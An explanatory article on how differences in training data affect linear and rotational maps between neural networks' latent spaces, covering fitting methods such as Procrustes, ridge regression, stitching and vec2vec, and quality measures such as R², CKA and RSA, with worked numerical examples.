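# How Differences in Training Data Affect Mappings Between the Latent Spaces of Neural Networks

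## What it means to map one model's latent space onto another's

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a label for a photograph or the next word of a sentence. Two networks trained separately will usually encode the same photograph as quite different lists of numbers, even when their answers agree. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have found that a simple function, often little more than one matrix multiplication, can convert many of these lists from one network's encoding into the other's. How well the conversion works depends on the networks' architecture, size and training data. The effect of the data is hard to determine, partly because every such comparison involves three different sets of data, which people easily confuse.

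### Representations and their coordinates

As a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers for the latest word. This vector is the layer's representation of the input, and the space of these vectors is the layer's latent space. Inputs that are similar in ways that matter for the task tend to have nearby vectors, so much of what the network has learned is in how the vectors are arranged rather than in their individual numbers.

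Swapping neurons 17 and 40 in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, swaps coordinates 17 and 40 of every representation in that layer but does not change the network's output for any input. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), a paper on methods that take a network's weights as input, states the general rule that any reordering P of a layer's neurons changes the representation x to Px but does not change the function the network computes. A layer of n neurons has n! such orderings, and which one a training run produces depends largely on the random starting weights.

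Where the next step of the network is linear, there is more freedom still. If the next layer computes Wx, and Q is any rotation, then Wx = (WQᵀ)(Qx), because QᵀQ is the identity. A network that stores Qx instead of x, and whose next layer has the weights WQᵀ, gives exactly the same results. (The trick fails at layers that apply a non-linear function to each coordinate separately, since such a function does not commute with a rotation.)

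In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same autoencoder several times from scratch on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. An autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. Theirs had a middle layer of only two numbers, so they could plot the latent space directly. The positions of the digits differed from run to run, but the distances between them stayed roughly the same, so each plot was a rotated or mirrored copy of the others, apart from a small distortion.

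Something similar seems to hold in small language models. In the single-author preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m that differed in their random seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy's representations, breaking them down into many features of which only a few are active at once, and then applied it to another copy. The autoencoder reconstructed the second copy's representations worse than a constant guess at their mean. After a single fitted rotation, it did almost as well as on the copy it was trained on.

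The coordinates are not entirely arbitrary, because the axes can matter within a network even if they don't match between networks. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the layers write to a shared running vector called the residual stream. In theory, no coordinate of that vector should be special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why some are special in practice and tentatively attributed it to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate's updates separately. In image networks, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that a randomly rotated network could not regain its accuracy through retraining. It also found that the neurons of two trained networks matched each other no better than those of two random networks, except in the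 narrowest networks.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how much the axes agree across 12 language models from six families. For each neuron of one model they picked the best-correlated neuron of another, checked the match on fresh sentences, and then repeated the exercise after a random rotation. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The drop appeared in every pair they compared, so it is probably real, but it is small. Even two models that shared an architecture and differed only in their seed reached just 0.30. McCann's claim that the rotation between seeds is purely random sits a little awkwardly beside this, though one of the tests behind that claim, the size of the rotation, would come out nearly the same if the neurons had merely swapped places.

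### Translating between two spaces

Comparing two latent spaces coordinate by coordinate is therefore close to useless. Moschella and colleagues compared FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word vectors learned from different training text, on about 20,000 words that both contain. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.01. When they instead described each word by its similarity to 300 anchors, which are inputs whose representations are known in both models, the average rose to 0.86. The two sets arranged the words in much the same way but used unrelated coordinate systems.

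A map is a function that turns the representation of an input in one model, the source, into the representation of the same input in another, the target. The usual form is

ŷ = Wx + b

where x is the source model's vector, ŷ is the estimate of the target model's vector, W is a matrix that can rotate, stretch and change the number of dimensions, and b is a constant shift.

A two-dimensional example shows how such a map can predict points not used to fit it. Suppose the source model places "cat" at (2, 1), "dog" at (3, 1) and "car" at (−1, 2), and the target model places them at (−1, 2), (−1, 3) and (−2, −1). Every word's coordinates differ between the models, but a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), takes each source point to its target point. If the map is known to be linear with no shift, the positions of "cat" and "dog" in both models are enough to determine the turn and predict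 the target position of "car" from its source position. This prediction is the real test of the map, because a flexible enough function can reproduce any list of pairs used to fit it.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out that the lower layers of one network cannot be plugged directly into the upper layers of another, even when the networks differ only in the order of their neurons. Their remedy, stitching, uses a small trained layer to map between the two. Researchers must choose how flexible such a map can be, and this choice determines which representations count as "the same". In the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether two sets of representations encode similar information up to a permitted transformation, such as a rotation,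 a rescaling or a linear map with a shift.

### Three sets of data

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the latent space of a language model trained on newspapers corresponds to that of one trained on medical journals. She runs 10,000 sentences from an encyclopedia through both models, fits a map on 8,000 and scores it on the remaining 2,000. The newspapers and journals are the model-training data, the 8,000 sentences are the map-fitting data, and the 2,000 are the test inputs.

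A poor score might mean that the medical model learned something different. But if she had fitted the map on football reports, the score might also have been poor with the same two models and the same 2,000 test sentences, because football reports hardly vary along the directions needed to represent an article on chemistry. If she had kept the encyclopedia map and tested it on drug leaflets, she might have got a third result with the same models. All three things happen in real experiments.

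The data used to train the networks can by itself change the similarity score. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trains networks on one, two or three tasks each and compares only those with no task in common. It uses CKA, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and needs no fitted map. Networks trained on two or three tasks scored about 0.85 in their later layers, and single-task networks scored lower. The single-task networks were accurate at their tasks, so poor learning does not explain the gap. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise describes groups of networks that have equal error rates but differ in how similar their members' internal representations are.

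*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) gives evidence for the effect of test inputs. It reports the CKA of every pair of 64 trained image models on 23 image datasets. The similarity of many pairs changed with the dataset, even though the models stayed the same and CKA requires no fitted map. Moderately similar pairs changed most. In the paper's illustration, two models may represent photographs of raccoons similarly but photographs of sunflowers differently.

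The data used to fit the map can matter most of all. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 language models, using questions from nine domains. They scored each map by R², the share of the variance in the target representations that the map predicts, which is negative when the map does worse than always guessing the mean. A map fitted on one domain scored 0.48 on new questions from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight, while a single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47. The same two models can therefore look half translatable or not translatable at all on the same test questions, depending on which questions were used to fit the map. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) shows a related effect in image models, scoring how closely many models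 agree about each picture. For animal pictures, the scores from maps fitted only on animals were almost unrelated to the scores from maps fitted without animals.

### How far apart the training data can be

"Different training data" covers anything from a reshuffle of the same examples to another language.

| Difference between the two models | Example |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Same images and labels; other starting weights and another order of examples |
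| Disjoint samples | Each model learns from a different half of one image collection |
| Fewer samples | 5,000 images for one model, 25,000 from the same source for the other |
| Other labels | Same photographs, with ten categories for one model and only "animal" or "object" for the other |
| Other classes | Only animals for one model, only vehicles for the other |
| Another domain | Newspapers for one model, medical journals for the other |
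| Another language | English text for one model, Finnish for the other |

The first row compares two runs on identical data. Even these don't match perfectly, so the other rows should be compared with their score, the same-data baseline. An R² of 0.6 for a map between the newspaper model and the medical model indicates a large effect of the data if two newspaper models reach 0.95, but hardly any effect if they reach 0.62.

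Scores need not fall steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. Off-the-shelf models also rarely differ in only one row. FastText and Word2Vec, for instance, differ in training method as well as text, and large language models from rival companies learn from web text that overlaps to a degree outsiders can seldom check. In the last row, the two models cannot read the same input, so researchers have to pair each text with a counterpart, as Moschella and colleagues did with Amazon reviews in two languages. Loosely matched pairs also lower the score.

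In the "snowflakes" scenario described by Bansal and colleagues, each network learns representations that are incompatible with every other network's, and training on different data only makes them less alike. In their "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations whatever their data. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is a later version of this idea.

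### What interpretability has at stake

Interpretability researchers look for structure inside networks that explains their behaviour. Two of their common tools use the latent space. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the representations, such as whether a film review is favourable. A direction is a vector that represents a concept; in many chat models, adding one particular direction to the residual stream makes the model refuse harmless requests. Armstrong and colleagues note that researchers usually build such tools from scratch for each model. If latent spaces correspond across models, a fitted map could transfer the tools between them, and a finding about one model would be some evidence about others. Otherwise, each finding applies only to the network in which it was made. Findings about individual neurons are less likely to transfer than findings about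 directions, because de Varda and colleagues measured only weak agreement between the axes of different models' latent spaces.

A map's failure can also be mistaken for a discovery about the models. Earlier in 2026, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted maps between 20 pairs of language models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and applied them to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The mean R² was −3.83, and −1.73 when they fitted the maps on GSM8K and applied them to TruthfulQA. They took this as strong evidence that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate, orthogonal parts of the latent space.

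The later paper, by an overlapping team, withdraws that reading and attributes the result to the maps' failure to extrapolate beyond the data used to fit them. This seems the better explanation, because a single linear map served all nine domains almost as well as nine specialised ones did, which would be hard to explain if each domain needed its own map. Fitting a map on broad data does not guarantee that it will extrapolate, since maps fitted on eight domains still scored −0.62 on the ninth. Even where the map works, an R² of 0.47 leaves about half of the variance unexplained. Some of the unexplained variance may reflect a real difference in what the models learned, and some may be noise. Little of it seems to come from the restriction to linear maps, because a more flexible non-linear map raised R² by only 0.05.

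## How the maps are fitted

To fit a map, a researcher decides which functions to allow and then looks among them for the one that best turns the source model's vectors into the target model's. Most methods start from the same material. The researcher runs a set of inputs through both models, subtracts each model's average vector, and stacks the results into two matrices, X for the source and Y for the target, with one row per input. Several of the methods then work from the product

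M = YᵀX

The entry in row i and column j of M is large when the activations of neuron i in the target model and neuron j in the source model tend to rise and fall together.

### Reorderings and rotations

The strictest family contains only reorderings of the neurons. The best reordering is the permutation matrix P (a single 1 in every row and column, zeros elsewhere) that minimises

‖XPᵀ − Y‖²

which is the summed squared distance between the translated source vectors and the target vectors. Reordering does not change the length of a vector, so this amounts to choosing one entry from each row and column of M so that the chosen entries add up to as much as possible. That is the assignment problem, familiar from matching workers to jobs, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly without trying every ordering.

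Both layers must have the same number of neurons, and the method can only undo reordering, so it fails if signs have also changed. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* that flipping the signs of coordinates in their autoencoder of human movement, like reordering them, leaves the training objective unchanged. For language models, the weak agreement between axes that de Varda and colleagues measured suggests that reordering alone would recover little.

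Orthogonal Procrustes allows any rotation, and mirror images too. (The name comes from the innkeeper of Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their feet to fit the bed, which is a little unfair on a method that forbids stretching.) It looks for the matrix W that minimises

‖XWᵀ − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

*Rotate2Think* (2026) gives the solution, which Schönemann published in 1966. A singular value decomposition splits M into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ is a diagonal matrix of stretch factors, the singular values. The best rotation is then

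W = UVᵀ

This follows from expanding the squared distance, where the only term that depends on W is −2 tr(WᵀM), with tr the sum of the diagonal entries. Substituting UΣVᵀ for M turns the trace into tr(ΣZ), where Z = VᵀWᵀU is also a rotation. No entry of a rotation matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest, and the distance smallest, when Z is the identity, which means W = UVᵀ. W is therefore M with all its stretch factors set to 1. A new source vector x then translates to W(x − μ₁) + μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors of the source and target models on the map-fitting data.

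Rotations preserve distances and dot products, as *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) notes, so each input keeps the same nearest neighbours. A rotation requires both spaces to have the same number of dimensions. When they differ, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, pad the shorter vectors with zeros.

### Least squares and ridge regression

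Without the constraint that W be a rotation, the matrix that minimises the same squared distance is

W = M(XᵀX)⁻¹

This is ordinary least-squares regression. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such a map can scale some directions more than others and shear the space, as well as rotate it. It can also change the number of dimensions or ignore some directions of the source space.

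This freedom means the method needs many pairs. With 500 pairs and source vectors of 768 dimensions, some linear map will generally fit all 500 pairs exactly, even if the target vectors are random. Even with enough pairs, if the source vectors hardly vary along some direction, XᵀX is close to zero there, its inverse is very large, and the map magnifies whatever noise it picked up in that direction. A rotation cannot do this because it preserves the length of every vector.

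Ridge regression is the usual remedy. It adds a penalty on large weights, α‖W‖², to the squared distance, and the solution becomes

W = M(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹

The penalty multiplies the least-squares weights along each eigenvector of XᵀX by λ/(λ + α), where λ is the eigenvalue. With α = 1, the weights along an eigenvector with λ = 100 keep 99% of their size, and those along one with λ = 0.01 keep about 1%. Researchers usually choose α by testing several values on pairs they left out of the fit.

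### A layer trained on the task

All of the methods so far try to reproduce the target model's vectors. Stitching aims at the target model's performance instead. The researcher freezes both networks and adjusts only S, the small layer between the source's lower layers and the target's upper layers, using gradient descent to minimise

Σ loss(upper layers(S(lower layers(x))), correct answer for x)

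Lenc and Vedaldi introduced trainable layers of this kind in 2015, according to Moschella and colleagues. The method needs inputs with correct answers but no target vectors. Researchers judge the result by the stitching penalty, which is the extra loss from stitching.

If S is linear, it can undo the same distortions as a map fitted by least squares, but its objective is looser. It doesn't penalize errors in directions that the upper layers ignore, which is sensible if the aim is a working model. But S can then map a picture of a terrier to any point that the upper layers would label "dog", including points where the target model would never put a terrier. Late in a classifier, where the source model has already separated the classes, S could perform very well while preserving very little of the finer structure.

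### Relative representations

The anchor method that Moschella and colleagues applied to word vectors needs no fitted map. It replaces each vector x by its list of cosine similarities to k anchors a₁, …, aₖ:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

Computing r(x) in both models with the same inputs as anchors gives two lists of equal length, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions. The first number in each list is the similarity to the first anchor, and so on. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling do not change the angles between vectors, so they do not change r(x). Shifting the whole space does change it, so Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation layers common in neural networks to keep the representations centred.

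The anchors have to suit the task. For a classifier, Moschella and colleagues recommend drawing them from every class so that the similarities distinguish the classes, though they also use anchors from outside the training distribution. Relative representations have two drawbacks. A classifier trained on ordinary vectors can't use them, so a new one has to be trained on relative representations before it can accept input from other models. Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, which can carry information. Maiorca and colleagues found that text encoders depended on length more than image encoders did, and they cite earlier work linking vector length to word frequency.

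### A worked example

In the earlier example, a quarter turn moved "cat" from (2, 1) in the source model, A, to (−1, 2) in the target model, B. The same turn moves two anchors from (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in B. The test input is "cat". The two spaces share an origin, so they do not need to be centred.

The anchors in A form the identity matrix, so M is the transpose of B's anchors, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). M is a rotation, so both of its singular values are 1 and Procrustes returns it unchanged. It correctly sends (2, 1) to (−1, 2). Least squares gives the same answer because XᵀX is the identity. The relative representation of the test input in A is (2/√5, 1/√5), or (0.894, 0.447). In B, the cosines of (−1, 2) with the anchors (0, 1) and (−1, 0) are also 0.894 and 0.447.

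If B's second axis is stretched by 3, the anchors move to (0, 3) and (−1, 0), and the test input moves to (−1, 6). M then has rows (0, −1) and (3, 0), with singular values of 3 and 1. Least squares keeps this matrix. Procrustes sets both singular values to 1, which gives the same quarter turn as before.

| Method | Prediction when B is rotated (correct: (−1, 2)) | Prediction when B is rotated and stretched (correct: (−1, 6)) |
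|---|---|---|
| Reordering | (2, 1) or (1, 2), a tie | (1, 2) |
| Procrustes | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Least squares | (−1, 2) | (−1, 6) |
| Ridge with α = 0.1 | (−0.91, 1.82) | (−0.91, 5.45) |

Reordering fails in both cases because the turn changes a sign. Giving Procrustes one overall scale factor helps only a little. The best factor is 2, which makes the prediction (−2, 4). Relative representations also fail, because the test input's list in the stretched B is (0.986, 0.164), which no longer matches the (0.894, 0.447) from A. A linear stitching layer could learn the stretched turn, but it might not, because the plain quarter turn works just as well if the upper layers of B depend only on whether the second coordinate is positive.

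The researcher can also rescale every coordinate in both models to the same variance before applying Procrustes. This removes the stretch because it happens to run along an axis of B, so Procrustes works again. Rescaling generally wouldn't remove a stretch along a diagonal.

### Maps through a shared space

Armstrong and colleagues needed 110 maps to connect their 11 models directly. A shared space requires only 11, one from each model into that space. Translating from one model to another then means applying the first model's map, followed by the inverse of the second's.

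*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* builds such a space using rotations. It starts with the average of all the models' matrices as a template, rotates each model's matrix onto it by Procrustes, and averages the rotated matrices to update the template. It repeats the last two steps until the template hardly changes. Restricting the maps to rotations also prevents them from agreeing perfectly by sending every input to zero, as unrestricted linear maps could, because rotations preserve length.

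Another safeguard is to require the mapped vectors to keep a fixed variance, as canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does for two models. CCA finds a direction in each space such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. These directions define a linear adapter from each model into a common set of coordinates.

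Models trained together can still need a fitted map. Brito and colleagues trained one autoencoder on several encodings of the same human movements, with a separate adapter for each encoding and a network that all of them shared. In the easiest case, two adapters received identical movements. Even then, the nearest neighbour of a clip's vector among the other adapter's vectors was the same clip only 5.9 to 17.7% of the time, depending on the seed. After the researchers fitted CCA on about 21,000 pairs, the figure on new clips rose above 99.6%, so the two sets of vectors did match, but in different coordinates. When the researchers instead supplied 64 paired clips during training, 88 to 90% of clips matched without a fitted map. However, one adapter's decoder still reconstructed movements much worse from the other adapter's vectors than from its own.

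### Translation without paired inputs

Every method above except stitching requires source vectors to be paired with their matching target vectors. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, regards this pairing as the essential ingredient because it singles out one of many equally good coordinate systems. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, try to do without it. Their method, vec2vec, translates text embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole passage and are mostly used for search. It is fitted on a million embeddings from each model, with different passages used for the two models.

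In vec2vec, an input adapter for each model leads into a shared network, and an output adapter leads back out to either model. All of these parts are non-linear. Four losses train them together:

- The adversarial loss uses extra networks that try to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, both in the target space and in the shared space. The translator improves by fooling them.
- The reconstruction loss penalises any change to an embedding that goes into the shared space and back out to its own model.
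- The cycle-consistency loss does the same for an embedding that goes to the other model and back.
- Vector space preservation penalises changes in the dot products between pairs of embeddings.

The adversarial loss only makes the translated embeddings resemble the target embeddings as a group, and the other three losses are meant to keep the map from scrambling points within that group. Vector space preservation is a soft version of the Procrustes constraint, since a map that preserved every dot product would be a rotation. The method seems to need all four losses. For one pair of models, top-1 accuracy was 91%, meaning that the correct target was the closest of 8,192 candidates for 91% of translated embeddings. Accuracy fell to zero without cycle consistency, vector space preservation, or the adversarial loss in the shared space. Cutting the source embeddings from a million to 50,000 reduced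 accuracy to 81%, and cutting them to 10,000 reduced it to 1%.

Across pairs of text models built on different underlying networks, top-1 accuracy ranged from 82% to 100%, though it was much lower on medical records, which are unlike the text used for fitting. These are the best of several training runs, however, and the runs vary a great deal. Jha and colleagues repeated the training with 15 random seeds for a related and an unrelated pair of models. For the related pair, 14 of the 15 runs reached 80% top-1 accuracy and the other reached 72%. For the unrelated pair, only 3 of 15 reached 80%. (The appendix prints the same two model names, E5 and GTE, for both experiments, so it is unclear which unrelated pair they used.)

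The good result for related models is also weaker evidence for the method than it seems. E5 and GTE both build on the language model BERT, and their embeddings are so alike that using one in place of the other without translation already gives a top-1 accuracy of 100%. The unrelated pair is the real test, and the method failed on it four times out of five.

Part of the difficulty may come from symmetry in the data. If four inputs lie at the corners of a square in both models, a quarter turn, a half turn and several reflections all map the square onto itself, so the positions alone cannot show which corner matches which. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) fits a plain rotation with few pairs or none, and reports that the method can settle on similar false alignments. It suggests that success depends on the data having little symmetry. According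 to the paper, false alignments can be recognised and the search restarted, but the method often still needed anchors for the embeddings of FastText and of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

### Whether a rotation is enough

Relative representations assume that two latent spaces differ by little more than a rotation and a change of scale. Maiorca and colleagues tested that assumption on pretrained image and text encoders. For each encoder they trained a simple linear classifier, then fed the classifier vectors translated from a different encoder. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a classifier scored 0.76 on average with its own encoder and 0.07 with another encoder's untranslated vectors. Translating the vectors by least squares raised the score to 0.62, and translating them by a rotation raised it to 0.71. The rotation scored higher than least squares on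 all nine datasets, and Maiorca and colleagues concluded that the encoders were related mostly by rotations.

At about the same time, Lähner and Moeller came to the opposite conclusion in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces* (2024). They compared different training runs of one architecture, and different architectures trained for the same task, and found that methods restricted to distance-preserving maps did worse than a general linear map. *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024), a follow-up from Maiorca's group, cites both papers as finding that a rotation works best in most cases, which is hard to reconcile with Lähner and Moeller's abstract.

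The two results conflict less than they seem to. Maiorca and colleagues say Lähner and Moeller's work concerns models trained end to end, and they got a similar result when they trained pairs of image autoencoders from scratch. On MNIST, the average cosine similarity between translated and true vectors was 0.90 for a rotation and 0.94 for a linear map with a shift. They concluded that such autoencoders differ by more than a rotation.

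The classifier experiment may also understate how well least squares can work. Maiorca and colleagues used about as many anchors as the vectors had dimensions, which is where least squares is most prone to overfitting. On CIFAR-100, least squares scored 0.62, while a linear map with a shift, fitted by gradient descent, scored 0.68. Because the data had already been centred, the shift added almost nothing, and both methods could produce practically the same maps. The gap therefore probably comes from the fitting procedure, and a ridge penalty might well have closed it.

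Rescaling also helped the winning rotation. Before fitting, Maiorca and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to unit variance in both models, and they reversed the rescaling afterwards. In the worked example, this removed a stretch that a rotation alone could not handle, so the complete translation is more flexible than a rotation. When they normalised only the length of the vectors, the rotation scored lower than the gradient-descent map, with 0.68 against 0.69 on CIFAR-100 and 0.60 against 0.66 on the text dataset DBpedia.

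Later evidence suggests that a rotation captures most of the mapping, but not all of it. McCann's rotation between copies of Pythia-70m that differed only in their seeds worked almost perfectly. *Barycentric alignment* rotated the latent spaces of 21 image classifiers of various architectures into one space, then tested whether a picture's vector in one model could be used to find the same picture in another model among 5,000 new pictures. For every classifier, the right picture came first at least 64% of the time, compared with 0.02% by chance. Yet the average correlation between a model's rotated coordinates and those of the other models was only 0.35 to 0.53. A rotation can evidently bring a vector close enough to its counterpart to identify it, yet leave much of the variation in the coordinates unexplained.

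*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the two families of maps on steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal representation to change its output. Across language models, an image generator and image classifiers, a rotation achieved 81 to 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. In the late layers of language models, the paper's rank-correlation score was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for ridge regression. The paper explains that a perfect rotation should not be expected because the usual training objective for classifiers and language models determines their representations only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch as well as rotate. An exact rotation exists only if the relevant dot products agree between the models, and in practice they agree approximately.

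### How flexible the map should be

In the worked example, whether the difference between A and the stretched model B matters depends on how the vectors are used. In A, "cat" lies at (2, 1) and "dog" at (3, 1). Suppose that "kitten" lies at (2, 2), so that both words are at distance 1 from "cat". In B, "dog" is at distance 3 from "cat" and "kitten" is still at distance 1. A search engine that ranks results by their distance from "cat" would rank the two words equally in A but put "kitten" first in B. A linear layer could cancel the stretch by dividing one of its weights by 3, and would then give identical results with either model.

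Least squares would show no difference between A and B, while Procrustes would show a large one. To test whether a linear probe could carry over from A to B, the linear map is the better choice, because with a rotation a harmless change of coordinates would look like a disagreement. A rotation is better for testing whether the same things are represented as similar in both models, since a linear map would hide the distortion being tested for.

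Besides stretching, a linear map can hide the fact that one model represents distinctions the other lacks. If the source model distinguishes breeds of dog and the target model represents only "dog", a linear map from source to target can ignore the breed directions and fit perfectly. Only the map from target to source would fail, because the target's vectors contain no information about breed. A rotation cannot discard anything, so it would fit badly in both directions. It is therefore worth fitting linear maps in both directions before calling two models equivalent.

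More flexible functions make the problem worse. A large enough non-linear network placed between two models could perform much of the target model's computation itself, and a good score would then reflect that network more than the source model. Brito and colleagues are cautious even about the 99.6% they obtained with CCA. Because the figure depends on the family of map and the number of pairs used to fit it, they take it as evidence that the match can be recovered, not that the two adapters share a coordinate system.

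## How the quality of a map is measured

Least squares returns a matrix for any two sets of vectors, even random ones, so the existence of a map doesn't show that two latent spaces are related. A researcher can judge the map by how far its translated vectors are from the true ones, or by how well the target model works when it receives them. Many papers skip the map and compute a similarity score directly from the two sets of vectors. These measures often give conflicting results for the same two models, and some rise for reasons unrelated to what the models learned.

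### Error on new inputs

R² compares the map's errors with the spread of the target vectors:

R² = 1 − Σ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²

Here yᵢ is the target model's vector for test input i, ŷᵢ is the map's estimate of it, and ȳ is the average target vector over the test inputs. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that always returns ȳ scores 0.

Take a toy version of the newspaper and medical models. Every text has three independent features: how formal it is (feature 1), how political (feature 2) and how clinical (feature 3). The newspaper model, A, keeps features 1 and 2 as its two coordinates, and the medical model, B, keeps features 1 and 3. Suppose that the features have variances of 4, 1 and 1 across the test inputs. The best linear map from A to B copies feature 1 and predicts the average for feature 3, about which A has no information. It accounts for 4 of the 5 units of variance in B's vectors,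 so R² is 0.80. (Some researchers compute R² for each coordinate and average the results, which here gives only 0.50, because the perfect coordinate and the hopeless one then count equally.)

R² becomes negative when the average squared error is larger than the variance of B's vectors. Suppose the map-fitting data consist of articles on health policy in which features 2 and 3 always have the same value. Least squares can then fit B perfectly by copying feature 2 into the coordinate where B keeps feature 3. On test inputs where the features are independent again, with variances of 1, 4 and 1, this map's average squared error is 4 + 1 = 5, while the variance of B's vectors is only 2, so R² is 1 − 5/2 = −1.5. A similar coincidence in the map-fitting data that no longer holds in the test inputs could explain the large negative scores that Armstrong and colleagues found outside the fitting domain.

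The top-1 accuracy reported for vec2vec is a retrieval score. In its general form, a test input counts as a success if its true target vector is among the k nearest to the translated one, out of all n test inputs:

top-k accuracy = (number of successes) / n

Random guessing among n candidates gives a top-k accuracy of k/n, so a top-1 accuracy of 50% is harder to reach with 5,000 candidates than with 300. It is also harder to reach with 300 reports on heart surgery than with 300 unrelated texts. Top-1 accuracy counts a translated vector as correct if no other candidate is closer to it than the right one, however far away the right one is. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* found that two language models, Llama3-8b and Qwen2.5-1.5b, had almost the same average correlation with the other models in the shared space (0.52 and 0.53), but their top-1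 accuracies were 97% and 55%.

### Performance in the target model

An error matters only if it affects something the target model does. The stitching penalty measures the effect on the model's task. If L is the loss on the test inputs and S is the stitching layer,

stitching penalty = L(target's upper layers ∘ S ∘ source's lower layers) − L(target)

where ∘ means that the layers on the left receive the output of those on the right. Bansal and colleagues point out that the penalty has the same units as the loss. A penalty of 3% on an image classification task means that replacing the target's lower layers with the source's costs about three percentage points of accuracy. It can also be negative, if the source's layers are better than the ones they replace. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) often reports relative accuracy instead, which is the stitched model's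 accuracy as a share of the target's.

The penalty depends on direction, which Bansal and colleagues consider an advantage. A symmetric score can show that two representations differ, but not that one is better. A drawback is that the penalty also depends on the task. If B's upper layers use only feature 1, the penalty for stitching A into B is zero, even though A lacks one of B's two features.

Interpretability researchers have a narrower interest, which is whether a probe or a steering direction still works after a map has carried it to another model. They can compare it with the same kind of tool built in the target model from scratch:

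recovery = (effect of the carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of the target's own tool − effect of no tool)

If the target's own probe is right 90% of the time, the carried probe 80% and random guessing 50%, recovery is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 75%. Dividing 80 by 90 would give 89%, but most of that would come from accuracy that guessing alone achieves.

Recovery depends on a single direction, so it can differ greatly from R². On inputs whose features have variances of 1, 0 and 4, the map from A to B has an R² of 0.2 because most of B's variance now lies in feature 3, but a steering direction for feature 1 would still carry over perfectly. No direction in A could change feature 3, even on inputs where R² is 0.80.

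### Similarity scores without a map

Linear CKA uses the matrix M = YᵀX from which several of the fitting methods start. With both sets of vectors centred,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is high when the pairs of inputs with large dot products in one model also have large dot products in the other. Rotating either space or rescaling it uniformly has no effect. Stretching one axis does have an effect, even though least squares can undo the stretch exactly. If A's two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and B is a copy with one axis stretched by 3, CKA is only 0.78. Bansal and colleagues add that a thousand coordinates of random noise would lower a model's CKA with other models, while a stitching layer could simply discard them.

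For the newspaper and medical models with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the only non-zero entry of YᵀX comes from the shared feature and is proportional to 4. The other two matrices each have entries proportional to 4 and 1, so CKA is 16/17, or 0.94. This is higher than the R² of 0.80 because CKA squares the variances, which gives feature 1 sixteen times the weight of feature 3 instead of four times.

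The scores change with the test inputs:

| Variances of features 1, 2 and 3 | R², A to B | R², B to A | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 1, 0, 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

Every row has the same models and the same two maps. If the inputs don't vary in how clinical they are, A can predict B perfectly. If they vary mostly in how clinical they are, A predicts B badly, but B predicts A perfectly because the only feature of A that still varies is the shared one. CKA has the same value in both directions, so it cannot reveal this difference.

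Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares distances. For each model, the researcher computes a dissimilarity D between every pair of inputs, commonly 1 minus the correlation between their vectors. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

RSA = Spearman correlation of D(source) and D(target) over all pairs of inputs

RSA ignores the actual sizes of the distances and uses only their order. Like CKA, it is symmetric.

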